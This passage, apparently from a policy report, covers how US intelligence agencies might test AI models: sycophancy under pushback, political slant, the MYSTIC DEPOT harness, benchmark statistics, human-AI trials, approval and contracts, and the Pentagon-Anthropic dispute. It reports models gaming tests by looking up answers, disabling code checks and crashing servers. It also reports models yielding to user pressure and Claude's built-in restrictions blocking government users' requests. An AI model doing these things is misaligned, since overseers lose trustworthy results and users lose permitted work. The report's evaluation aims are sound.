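| Always the same | 140 | 20 (14%) | 0 |
| Not always the same | 40 | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |

A second model with the same percentages in each row, but with 80 firm answers and 100 uncertain ones, would switch on about 41% of questions after an objection and 12.5% after a repeat, a gap of 29 points. It would look considerably more sycophantic than the first, although the two respond to pressure in the same way when equally sure. An agency that reports the rows separately can see whether it needs a model that is better at resisting pressure or one that knows the subject better.

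The wording of an objection also affects how often a model gives in. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) compared 11 challenges that didn't propose an answer with 6 that named a specific wrong one, such as "Someone thinks it might be" followed by the wrong option. Every model gave in more often when the challenge named an answer, though the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same. Analysts usually have a particular theory in mind, so a test that uses only objections that don't name an answer may underestimate how often a model would give in to them.

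Pressure can also build over a conversation or come from information about the user. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) selected multiple-choice questions that models still answered correctly after the researchers swapped the options, to exclude lucky guesses. All three models gave in to the user's opinion more often when it came up over several rounds, or through a description of the user, than when the user stated it once. An agency's tool may have access to an analyst's office and past work, so testers should ask the same question under different user profiles.

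To test whether a model adopts users' opinions, testers can give it the same case file several times and change only the user's view. One user thinks a rocket launch was a missile test, another thinks it was a satellite launch, and a third has no opinion. If the model puts the chance of a missile test at 70% for the first user and 40% for the second, the users' opinions have shifted its estimate by 30 points. The users should base their views only on the file, because an expert's opinion based on other information would be real evidence. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a study of 11 models that supported whichever side the user took in 48% of moral disputes.

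To test whether a model accepts false premises, testers can write pairs of questions that differ only in whether the premise is true. The model should correct the false premise and answer the other question without inventing objections. Graders should ignore its tone, since a model can be polite or admit uncertainty and still correct the user.

### Check that good evidence changes the answer

A model that never changed its answers would pass every pushback test but would be useless to an analyst with new information, so testers also need to measure whether good evidence changes its answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* calls a switch from a correct answer to a wrong one regressive, and the reverse progressive. Its tests used both arguments for correct answers and wrong answers that a language model wrote with convincing but incorrect support. The objections ranged from simple disagreement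 to an explanation, a journal citation or a claim to be an expert.

A progressive switch, from a wrong answer to a right one, isn't always a good sign. If the user names the right answer and the model accepts it without a reason, the model may just be agreeing again. An agency could instead choose questions that the model got wrong because it lacked a key report, and then supply that report. It could also supply a weak report that points to a wrong answer. A good model should change its answer much more often for the key report than for the weak one, whether or not the analyst likes the result.

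*Not One Belief* (2026) compared challenging a model's answer without offering evidence, as in "are you sure?", with asking the question again. The challenges caused models to abandon correct answers, and neither method corrected wrong ones. An analyst who routinely challenges a tool this way to check its work could therefore make its answers less accurate.

### Separate sycophancy from political slant

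A sycophantic model changes its answers to suit the user, while a slanted model favours one side whoever is asking, and a model could do both. Testers can look for slant by asking neutral questions about disputed political subjects and comparing the answers with an agreed set of facts. To test for sycophancy, they can then add different users' opinions to the same questions and see how much the answers change.

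CAISI published a test of this kind in September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The test used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. DeepSeek V3.1's rate was 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

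CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their weights instead of through the company's service, so the slant probably comes from the models and not from a filter on the website. Just Security likewise warns that a Chinese model on American hardware can still deny the Tiananmen Square massacre.

In December 2025 CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking from a larger set of questions. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. The scores aren't comparable with the earlier DeepSeek figures because the questions changed, but the new test included an older DeepSeek model, R1-0528, which was about as censored as Kimi in Chinese.

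Counting repeated narratives misses other kinds of slant. CEIAS, a European research institute, describes a 2026 study of nine models and 145 politically sensitive questions. The Chinese models refused to answer 30–60% of the time and the Western ones 0–3%. When the Chinese models did answer, they sometimes disputed the question's premise, left out important information or invented facts. Omissions may be harder for an analyst to notice than slogans, so graders need a list of the facts a complete answer should include.

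A model's origin also doesn't reliably predict its slant. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, while a second model created from it said the evidence showed that the state had held them in such camps. An agency should therefore test the exact version in a contractor's product rather than assume it shares its parent model's slant.

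CAISI's later public reports on Chinese models don't include slant results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers capability and cost. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers hijacking and safeguards but has no section on political narratives. CAISI's July assessment of Kimi K3 focused on hacking ability. In an August letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked whether CAISI would still test models for propaganda. He pointed out that the administration's own AI Action Plan directs CAISI to do this research and publish the results "as appropriate". CAISI may still be running the tests and sharing the results privately.

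The plan's instruction covers only Chinese models. CAISI included American models for comparison, but it tested them for Chinese narratives, so its results show little about whether American models treat US government positions as settled facts. An agency would need its own test for that, such as asking a model to assess a US ally and a US rival on identical evidence.

### Who decides what counts as bias

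An agency that finds a slant may want the vendor to fix it, but it then has to decide what a neutral answer looks like. According to the text that ETO AGORA reproduces, the new testing provisions in Section 6603, Congress's December 2025 provision on testing standards, don't authorise intelligence officers to make a current or potential vendor change a model to favour one viewpoint.

The clause prevents officials from claiming that the testing provisions give them this power, but it isn't a general ban, so officials might still look for authority in another law. It covers orders to vendors but doesn't mention changes an agency makes itself through fine-tuning or standing instructions. Officials can still test for slant and refuse to buy a model. They could also ask a vendor to correct a false statement, though the vendor might see a disputed correction as an order to favour a viewpoint.

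NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum, forbids national security agencies to develop or use American AI technologies to "embed ideological bias". The ban doesn't cover foreign models, and the memorandum doesn't define ideological bias, although it defines terms such as reliability and steerability. The ban has force because the White House also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies.

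Together, the two rules could protect neutral analysis. An official who wanted a model to play down a threat or praise a president's policy couldn't use the testing standards to demand it, and an employee who objected could point to the ban. Taxpayers can also reasonably object to paying for a tool that quietly promotes its developer's politics.

Political appointees could end up deciding what counts as bias. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) already uses the word "ideological" for the Biden-era memorandum, whose framework included ordinary risk-management rules. A Lawfare essay, whose author was inside the White House and the CIA in 2025, describes public firings of senior officers and the loss of security clearances for dissent. A vendor that fears losing its contract might train its model to avoid conclusions the administration dislikes, which would make the model sycophantic towards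 the government instead of the individual user.

It can be hard to tell whether an agency is enforcing neutrality or applying political pressure. The CIA retracted products in February, for example, and a critic could say that decision was itself political.

Agencies could reduce the risk by writing the test before they see any model's answers. They could swap the countries or parties in a question, keep the evidence the same, and check whether the model's standards change. Reviewers with different political views could grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. This would leave less room for an appointee to label an unwelcome answer as biased, though somebody would still have to choose the questions.

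### What intelligence agencies have said about sycophancy

No public document, solicitation or official remark from a US intelligence agency seems to name sycophancy in AI models. The closest is the Air Force research question on objectivity and political independence that Air University published.

Agencies may be testing for sycophancy under another name, such as "objectivity", "trustworthiness" or "bias". But a general test of objectivity might use only neutral questions, and a model could pass it and still give in as soon as an analyst objected. The name wouldn't matter if the test included pushback, but no public description mentions any.

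The tests may also be classified. An agency would have good reason to hide its questions and results, since an adversary could exploit a model known to agree too easily. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the missing word, because IARPA openly funds research on backdoors and hallucinations, which adversaries could also exploit.

Or agencies may not be doing the tests. Even OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process until a faulty update reached the public, and an agency could assume that vendors have since fixed the problem. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right, and the reason may vary by agency. An agency that wanted to start could run the basic pushback test with a few hundred questions and ordinary access to the model.

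## Test the model in the work it will do

A model can stand up to pushback, cite real reports and pass a backdoor scan, and still fail once analysts start using it. Each of those tests measures one thing under good conditions, but in daily work a good answer depends on several steps in a row. Suppose each of four steps goes right 95% of the time: the search tool finds the right report, the report is still current, the model reads it correctly, and the analyst notices any important caveat. If the steps are independent, all four go right only about 81% of the time (0.95^4).

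### How a sound model fails in use

Stale data is hard to catch by testing the model alone. If a database still lists a building as a barracks five years after the army left, a model that accurately repeats the entry will be wrong about the building. An agency can look for this problem by testing on a copy of its real database, including old entries, instead of a clean sample. Testers should check whether the tool shows the date of each record and flags newer reports that contradict it.

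Retrieval may also work on 500 tidy documents but do badly on millions of real files that include scanned pages, duplicates and a dozen spellings of the same name. Because of permissions, two analysts with different clearances may get different answers to the same question, and neither may know what the tool left out.

Users check a model's output less when they are in a hurry. Army leaders want units to be able to choose or dismiss a thousand targets in an hour, according to *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025). Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, also described a team of 20 people using AI that matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war. If 20 people made a thousand decisions in an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's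 time. A test that gives analysts an afternoon to check a model's output won't show how well they would check it in 72 seconds.

Networks fail too, especially on ships and near the front line. When the connection drops, a tool might stop, search only the files stored locally, or switch to a smaller model on the local machine. The last two are more dangerous if the screen looks the same as before. Testers can cut the connection halfway through a task and check whether the tool shows the user that its answer is incomplete.

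Public benchmarks rarely cover any of this. Many well-known ones use fixed lists of questions with clean data and clear answers, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* reports that the number of benchmark studies involving language models grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2% concerned defence, and most of those were about text-based cyberattacks or biosecurity. The count comes from a simple search of a public archive, so it leaves out anything classified. An agency that wants to know how a model will do in intelligence work will probably have to build the test itself. It has good reason to do so, because AI has sometimes fallen short of the hype in early military use, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military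 missions today*.

### MYSTIC DEPOT

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office in Silicon Valley that buys commercial technology, partnered with ODNI to ask companies for a common way to test AI systems for government work. The request was named MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing*, officials wanted a set of government benchmarks and an evaluation harness to run them. An evaluation harness is software that runs the same tests on different models and records the scores. Officials planned to use it in many programmes.

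The harness would have a model interface to connect it to the system being tested and an execution engine to give that system its tasks. A scoring component would measure the results, and a reporting layer would present them. Another component would load and evaluate models automatically and keep monitoring them. The harness has to work on unclassified machines, in classified clouds and on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. On an air-gapped network, it can't send answers to a commercial model for grading, so the agency has to install everything the harness needs beforehand.

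DIU also wanted the harness to simulate overloaded operations and failing networks "in a controlled, reproducible environment". Otherwise, a model tested when the network was performing badly would look worse than the others. The harness must also give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors", as Peck reported for Military Times, and produce results that decision-makers can understand and act on.

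DIU asked for a benchmarking method that companies could apply to unclassified, secret and top secret work. DefenseScoop lists the steps the method has to cover, and the table shows how they might apply to a hypothetical tool that summarises overnight reports on foreign ports.

| Step | What testers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements elicitation | Find out what users need | Analysts want one page on which warships arrived or left |
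| Task decomposition | Split the job into parts they can measure | Find the reports, merge duplicates, note conflicts, write the summary |
| Input design | Collect or write the test material | Reports from 200 past nights, some of them outdated or contradictory |
| Scoring criteria | Decide what counts as a good answer | Deduct one point for a missed ship and five for an invented one |
| Baseline | Score something familiar for comparison | Run an open-weight model and a group of analysts on the same nights |
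| Validation | Check that a high score predicts good work | See whether analysts make fewer mistakes with the higher-scoring tool |
| Maintenance | Keep the test useful as models and needs change | Replace nights that every model gets right |
| Gaming resistance | Prevent high scores from models that haven't done the work | Keep half of the nights secret from vendors |

The order of the steps is sensible, because an agency that starts with a convenient benchmark may end up measuring whatever that benchmark happens to cover. Best-practice guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, also recommends defining objectives before selecting tests.

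According to Jamison (2026) in *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*, the baselines should come from open models. This makes sense because an agency can keep an open model's weights and run exactly the same version again in two years. But an open model's score doesn't show whether AI does the job better than the people who do it now, so the agency also needs its analysts' scores on the same tasks.

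An agency that tests models at all three classification levels could learn how far to trust its unclassified tests, which it can share with vendors and outside experts. If matching unclassified and top secret tests rank several models in the same order, the agency can use the unclassified test for early screening.

The harness must also support automated red-teaming, in which software sends the model hostile prompts. Automation makes it easy to repeat known attacks on every new model, but it is less likely to find new attacks, so the agency would still need people to look for them.

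### What the public accounts of the call leave out

None of the published accounts of MYSTIC DEPOT mentions analytic standards, fabrication or sycophancy. The call requires the harness to test for hostile attacks, but whether it also checks for invented sources seems to depend on who writes the scoring criteria. ODNI could easily add such a check, since it wrote ICD 203, the directive on analytic standards, and is a partner in the project.

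The omission is fairly weak evidence about what officials want. DIU deliberately describes problems more broadly than a traditional solicitation would, so that companies can propose solutions it hasn't thought of. A company could have offered a fabrication benchmark without being asked. But the call does mention network failures and hostile prompts, which suggests that its writers had those problems in mind.

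DIU doesn't appear to have announced a winner. It often makes awards within 60 to 90 days, according to DIU's *Work With Us*. Responses were due on 24 March, so an award at that pace would have come by late June. DIU may have chosen a company without announcing it, or dropped the project. The standard test methods that NSPM-11 ordered in June could also have changed what the government needs from a harness.

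In the meantime, the gap the project was meant to fill may remain. The Defense Department lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended uses, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. Drafting an assessment is a very open-ended use.

### Stop the model from gaming the test

A benchmark can leak into a model's training data, for example when somebody posts the questions online. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that, to address this problem, NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation platform grades models in selected areas on data that nobody else has. Intelligence agencies can do the same with classified files, but they should be careful about who sees the questions, because a vendor's cleared engineers could tune a model to a test they have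 seen, even without meaning to.

Agents have more ways to cheat because they can act during the test. CAISI found that some models looked up solutions to hacking challenges online. Others crashed a server by flooding it with traffic when the task was to exploit a particular flaw in it. In coding tests, some models switched off the checks on their code or wrote code that worked only for the test. CAISI sorts these cases into solution contamination, where the model obtains information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in how the test awards points.

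In a test of intelligence work, an agent searching a classified network for a ship's location might come across the finished assessment that testers are using as the answer key. If the scoring software checks only that each cited report exists, a model can raise its score by citing real but irrelevant reports.

Testers can find some of this by reading the record of what the agent did, but that record may be thousands of pages long. If an agent cheats in 1% of its runs, a tester who reads 50 randomly chosen runs has about a 61% chance of seeing no cheating (0.99^50). CAISI therefore recommends that evaluators consider using AI tools to read the full records. These tools can miss things too, so testers should plant a few examples of cheating and count how many the tools find.

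The harness may also be faulty. In a study of harnesses and their faults, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a move from running benchmarks by hand to controlling the whole evaluation through a configuration file. This saves a lot of work, but a wrong setting can distort every score. For example, the scoring software might mark "14 May" wrong because the answer key has "May 14". An agency can check for such errors before testing any model by running the harness on prepared answers whose correct scores it already knows.

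### How many questions a test needs

Even a well-built benchmark can be too small for the decision an agency wants to make. Suppose a model makes 16 mistakes on 400 questions, an error rate of 4%. If the questions are independent, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.019

The margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way, so the true rate is probably between 2% and 6%. Suppose a rival model makes 12 mistakes, or 3%, on a test of the same size. The difference is 1 point, with a margin of about 2.5 points, so the agency can't tell which model is better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 3% and 4%, it would need about 5,300 questions for each model.

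An agency can compare two models somewhat better by giving both the same questions and looking only at those that one got right and the other got wrong. For example, both models might fail 10 questions, the first alone another 6, and the second alone another 2. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2 would still happen about 29% of the time. An agency with this result should choose between them on price, speed or some other test.

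Mistakes on a test can also come in groups, as they do in a draft, which widens the margin of error. If an agency writes 10 questions on each of 40 case files, and a model's mistakes cluster moderately by file (a correlation of 0.2 within each file), the 400 questions give only about as much information as 143 independent ones, and the margin rises to more than 3 points. Forty files is a lot to prepare, but adding files narrows the margin more than adding questions to the same files.

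A vendor's sales material may give scores to a tenth of a percentage point, which is less than half a question on a 400-question test.

### Test people and AI together

An agency usually wants to know how well its analysts do with the tool. According to Peck, DIU's call for the MYSTIC DEPOT harness requires tests to show whether teams of people and AI "achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". Subject experts would also judge how easy the tool is to use and how much work it creates for its users.

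CSIS uses the term "uplift studies" for comparisons of the same task done with and without AI, and likens them to randomised trials in medicine. In a simple version, each analyst works through a dozen case files, half with the tool and half without, assigned at random. Everyone gets the same amount of time. Graders who don't know which drafts involved AI then score them all. The AI also does the files alone. If the agency let analysts choose when to use the tool, they might save it for the easy files, which would make the tool look better than it is.

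The joint score can hide how rarely analysts catch the model's mistakes. In an invented example, analysts alone answer 80% of 200 questions correctly, and the model alone answers 85%, or 170. Analysts working with the model accept all 170 of its correct answers and 25 of its 30 mistakes, and correct the other 5. Together they get 175 right, or 87.5%, which beats both separate scores, but they let through 83% of the model's errors. If the model's data later goes stale and it gets only 60% right, and the analysts go on trusting it as before, the joint score drops to about 67%, well below the 80% they would get alone.

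An agency should therefore also report the share of the model's wrong answers that analysts accept, which measures over-reliance, and the share of its correct answers that they reject. Better training might reduce one and increase the other. An analyst who distrusts everything the model produces will catch its mistakes but gain nothing from using it.

Doctors are a useful comparison because, like intelligence analysts, they make judgements from incomplete evidence. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, along with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors' diagnostic accuracy averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who got unaltered advice.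 All 44 had taken a course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically, and were free to ignore the advice.

The trial was small and had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether the misled doctors would have done better alone. But it suggests that telling users to check the output isn't enough. Intelligence agencies could easily copy the design by planting a few errors in a tool's drafts during a trial and counting how many reach the final version.

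Users may also misjudge whether a tool helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks and could use AI on a randomly chosen portion of them. They took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%. Today's coding agents are far better, so the slowdown is probably out of date. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is more relevant to an agency that plans to rely on a satisfaction survey.

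Trials with people are expensive and slow, so an agency can't repeat them for every release, and the vendor may have a newer model by the time the results arrive. The agency could run automated tests on each release and save the trials for new kinds of work, or for models that behave very differently from the last one. CSIS suggests treating a model like a junior staff officer and judging how well it interprets a commander's intent and deals with ambiguity. This is reasonable, but graders will disagree more about these qualities than about a ship's location.

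### Programmes for particular missions

Some agencies have started on their own tests. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which studies foreign militaries, asked industry for ideas in January 2026, two months before MYSTIC DEPOT. Its *Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability Request for Information* (2026) acknowledged that systems for analysis, collection, operations, targeting and business management may each need different tests. The agency also wanted common standards so that people could compare the results.

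The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was particularly interested in automated testing that continues from development through daily use. It wanted measures that both engineers and the senior leaders who authorise systems could understand. Other organisations might also use what DIA builds, because it oversees parts of the wider defence intelligence enterprise. DefenseScoop's *Defense Intelligence Agency seeks AI validation tools* reports that the request for these tools came in the same week as a new Pentagon AI strategy, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was pushing for an "AI-first" force.

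DIA's request addresses sound analysis a little more directly than the public accounts of MYSTIC DEPOT do. It lists accuracy among the qualities that AI must demonstrate, refers to "trustworthy outputs", and requires any method to follow relevant Intelligence Community Directives. For a tool that drafts analysis, those presumably include ICD 203, but the request doesn't mention that directive, fabrication or sycophancy. DIA was also only seeking ideas, and the request closed on 6 February without committing the agency to buy or test anything.

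NGA runs the closest thing to a formal certification scheme. In August 2024 it announced a pilot, Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM), to accredit computer vision models, which find and identify objects in images. GEOINT is intelligence from imagery and maps. NGA hoped to set a government standard for the models' robustness and reliability, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Whitworth said that by May 2025 NGA had accredited two models, one for its targeting programme, NGA Maven, and one that another intelligence agency had developed.

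Accreditation covers how a team develops and tests its models, including how robust its procedures are, according to NGA (2024). A good process makes a good model more likely, but a model trained mostly on pictures of deserts may still perform poorly on pictures of snow. An agency that wants to use an accredited model somewhere new should test it on images from there. Whitworth also announced criteria for a model card, a short document that describes a model. The card could help buyers spot such gaps if it lists the conditions the developer tested.

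Whitworth promised to keep the process quick, "not like an onerous authority-to-operate", the security approval that government systems need before use. In 2026 NGA invited companies to join a 90-day version, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). Accredited models may give companies an advantage in winning contracts. That is a good reason to take part, but it also makes companies more tempted to build models to pass the assessment.

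NGA can also try a product before it has a formal need for one, under no-cost agreements called bailments. It made 53 of these between 2018 and May 2025, and more than a dozen had led to a contract or a research agreement by then. Whitworth said they take as little as two weeks to set up. A language model for analysts could go through the same kind of trial, but no public scheme accredits such models. Models that analyze images are easier to certify because people can usually agree on what a picture shows, such as whether it contains a tank.

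### The strike on a school in Minab

A strike in Iran shows how hard it can be to tell whether data, people or software were at fault. The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, and Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings on the cause by 26 November.

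Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. If Anthropic doesn't know, outsiders can't tell whether a better model would have made a difference.

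Maven is much older than today's language models. The Pentagon set it up in 2017 as its flagship project for bringing AI into military work, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. It combines image analysis with other data and tools. NGA accredited a Maven model in 2025, but that doesn't show that the model was involved in Minab or that it failed.

The reported causes could all be true, and Palantir could still be right. Software can work as designed and still pass an out-of-date record to someone who has too little time to question it. Amodei's point about the final decision doesn't settle the matter, because a person who sees only the old record can approve the strike in good faith. If the record was the main problem, a more accurate model might have changed nothing. If people ignored warnings, the problem may have been who received them and whether anyone had the authority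 to stop the strike.

An agency could test for this combination before a war. It could give a targeting team a practice list on which one school still has an old military label, include a recent photograph of children in the schoolyard, and have a colleague send a warning. The team would work at wartime speed, sometimes with the AI switched off. Testers would record whether anyone took the school off the list, and why.

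## Approve the model, write the contract and keep checking

After the trials, a senior official must decide whether the system may run on the agency's network. This decision, called an authorisation to operate, generally follows a risk management framework from NIST. The team that runs the system lists its machines, software and connections, then chooses security controls such as encryption, login rules, activity logs and deadlines for fixing known flaws. An assessor tests the controls and reports any gaps. The official then accepts the remaining risk, sets conditions or refuses.

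These controls mainly concern who can get into the system, what they can reach and whether anyone would notice an attack. A drafting tool could meet all of them and still regularly cite sources that don't exist, so each agency also has to decide whether the tool's answers are good enough for the job.

### How Claude was approved

A lawsuit has made some of this process public for Anthropic's Claude. The Defense Department cleared Anthropic for top secret projects after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In June 2025 the department and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, authorised Claude for cloud systems at the highest unclassified security levels. Cloud providers and the department test each new Claude model before approving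 it for operational use. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its responses with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

This account comes from a declaration by an Anthropic executive. The government didn't rebut it and relied on its description of the tests in one of its own arguments, so it is fairly good evidence that the Pentagon tests models' behavior as well as their security. It doesn't show whether any of the prompts check for invented sources or sycophancy.

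| Approval | What officials check | What the user agency still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance for the company | Whether it can protect classified information | Whether its product works |
| Cloud authorisation | The security of the hosting service | How the model behaves there |
| Authorisation to operate | The controls on one installation | Whether the answers are accurate enough |
| Evaluation of a model version | Its responses to a set of prompts | How it does on the agency's own files and tasks |

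### Share an approval without stretching it

ODNI's shared repository of authorisations is meant to save time and money and covers all the apps that have undergone a cybersecurity review, according to CyberScoop's *ODNI tackles AI, threat hunting, app cybersecurity in year-one tech review*. Suppose five agencies want the same tool, a full review takes 12 weeks, and checking another agency's review takes two. One review and four checks would take 20 weeks of work, instead of 60 for five full reviews. ODNI is also arranging for intelligence agencies and the Pentagon to share classified commercial cloud services, Defense One reported. An agency should be able to reuse another's review more easily when both run the tool in the same cloud.

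Sharing a review also gives agencies fewer chances to catch a flaw. If each review has a 60% chance of finding a certain flaw, and the reviews are independent, five reviews would all miss it about 1% of the time (0.4^5). A single shared review would miss it 40% of the time, and all five agencies would then be using a model with that flaw.

An agency might also take approval for one use as approval for another. Suppose one agency approves a model for translating foreign newspapers, and a second relies on that approval to use it for summarising informants' reports. The encryption and login rules may suit both jobs, but nobody has tested whether the model presents a rumour as something the informant saw. Each entry in the repository should list the exact version, its settings, the data it can read, the approved tasks and the tests behind the approval. It is unclear whether the repository covers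 AI models. NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum, separately told officials to start joint exchanges of AI data and models by early October.

### Write control of the model into the contract

The White House's NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that staff depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This covers what a company is able to do as well as what it has promised not to do. A vendor that hosts a model on its own servers can always switch it off, and a contract can only set penalties for doing so. An agency that runs the weights on its own machines faces much less of this risk.

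The memorandum doesn't define a material change. A vendor could change the model's behavior without changing its weights, by rewriting its standing instructions or tightening a filter. A careful contract would cover these changes too, set a notice period, and require the vendor to keep the old version available while the agency tests the new one. It could also set a maximum rate of invented citations. NSPM-11 doesn't require such a term, but an agency that wants one will have far more leverage before it signs.

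The memorandum orders officials to drop companies that repeatedly act against its policies. They can terminate a contract for default if the company broke it, or for convenience even if the company isn't at fault. The order also covers subcontractors. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), reads the order as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The order doesn't mention usage terms, but a company that forbids a use could arguably "prevent use of" a system.

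Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year when national security requires them. A waiver may cover urgent operations, testing, sharing intelligence about threats, or other critical work. The agency head must personally report each one in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. The testing exception is useful because an agency may want to know what a model can do even if it would never buy the model. The memorandum doesn't specify whether an agency can renew a waiver, and it doesn't require anyone to tell Congress.

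### Freeze the tested version or take the new one

Test results apply only to the version the agency tested, so the agency has a good reason to keep using it. But NSPM-11 tells agencies to give staff the most advanced models "without delay" and to update their purchasing so that staff no longer have weaker models than the public has.

On a classified network, keeping a model fixed is easier than keeping it current. A deployed Claude model doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic can't update it like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it, and testing then starts again. If a vendor released a new model every 13 weeks and testing took eight, staff would have the newest model for only five weeks in every 13. If testing took longer than 13 weeks, they would never have the newest model.

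Waiting to adopt a new release may leave an agency using a model that is less accurate or easier to hijack. But a more capable model can be worse in some ways, such as giving in more easily to a mistaken user, as the statics test showed. An agency could at first allow only low-risk uses of the new release, and keep the old model for finished assessments until the new one passes the slower tests. For a few weeks, it could also give both models the same questions and check where their answers differ.

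### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could choose and attack targets without human direction. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept those two prohibitions.

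Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command should govern how the military uses its tools, and that no vendor should have a veto. It also feared that a model might refuse or fail during an operation.

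On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. He formally designated it on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public. She noted that the government no longer relied on its early claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once it was running on military systems. The day after the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael, whose memo justified it, wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

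An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. The majority pointed out that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

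The two courts interpreted some of the same events differently. Judge Lin noted that a well-known case of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, not the version it makes for national security users. She also found it undisputed that, before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had told the Pentagon the company had no objection to the operation.

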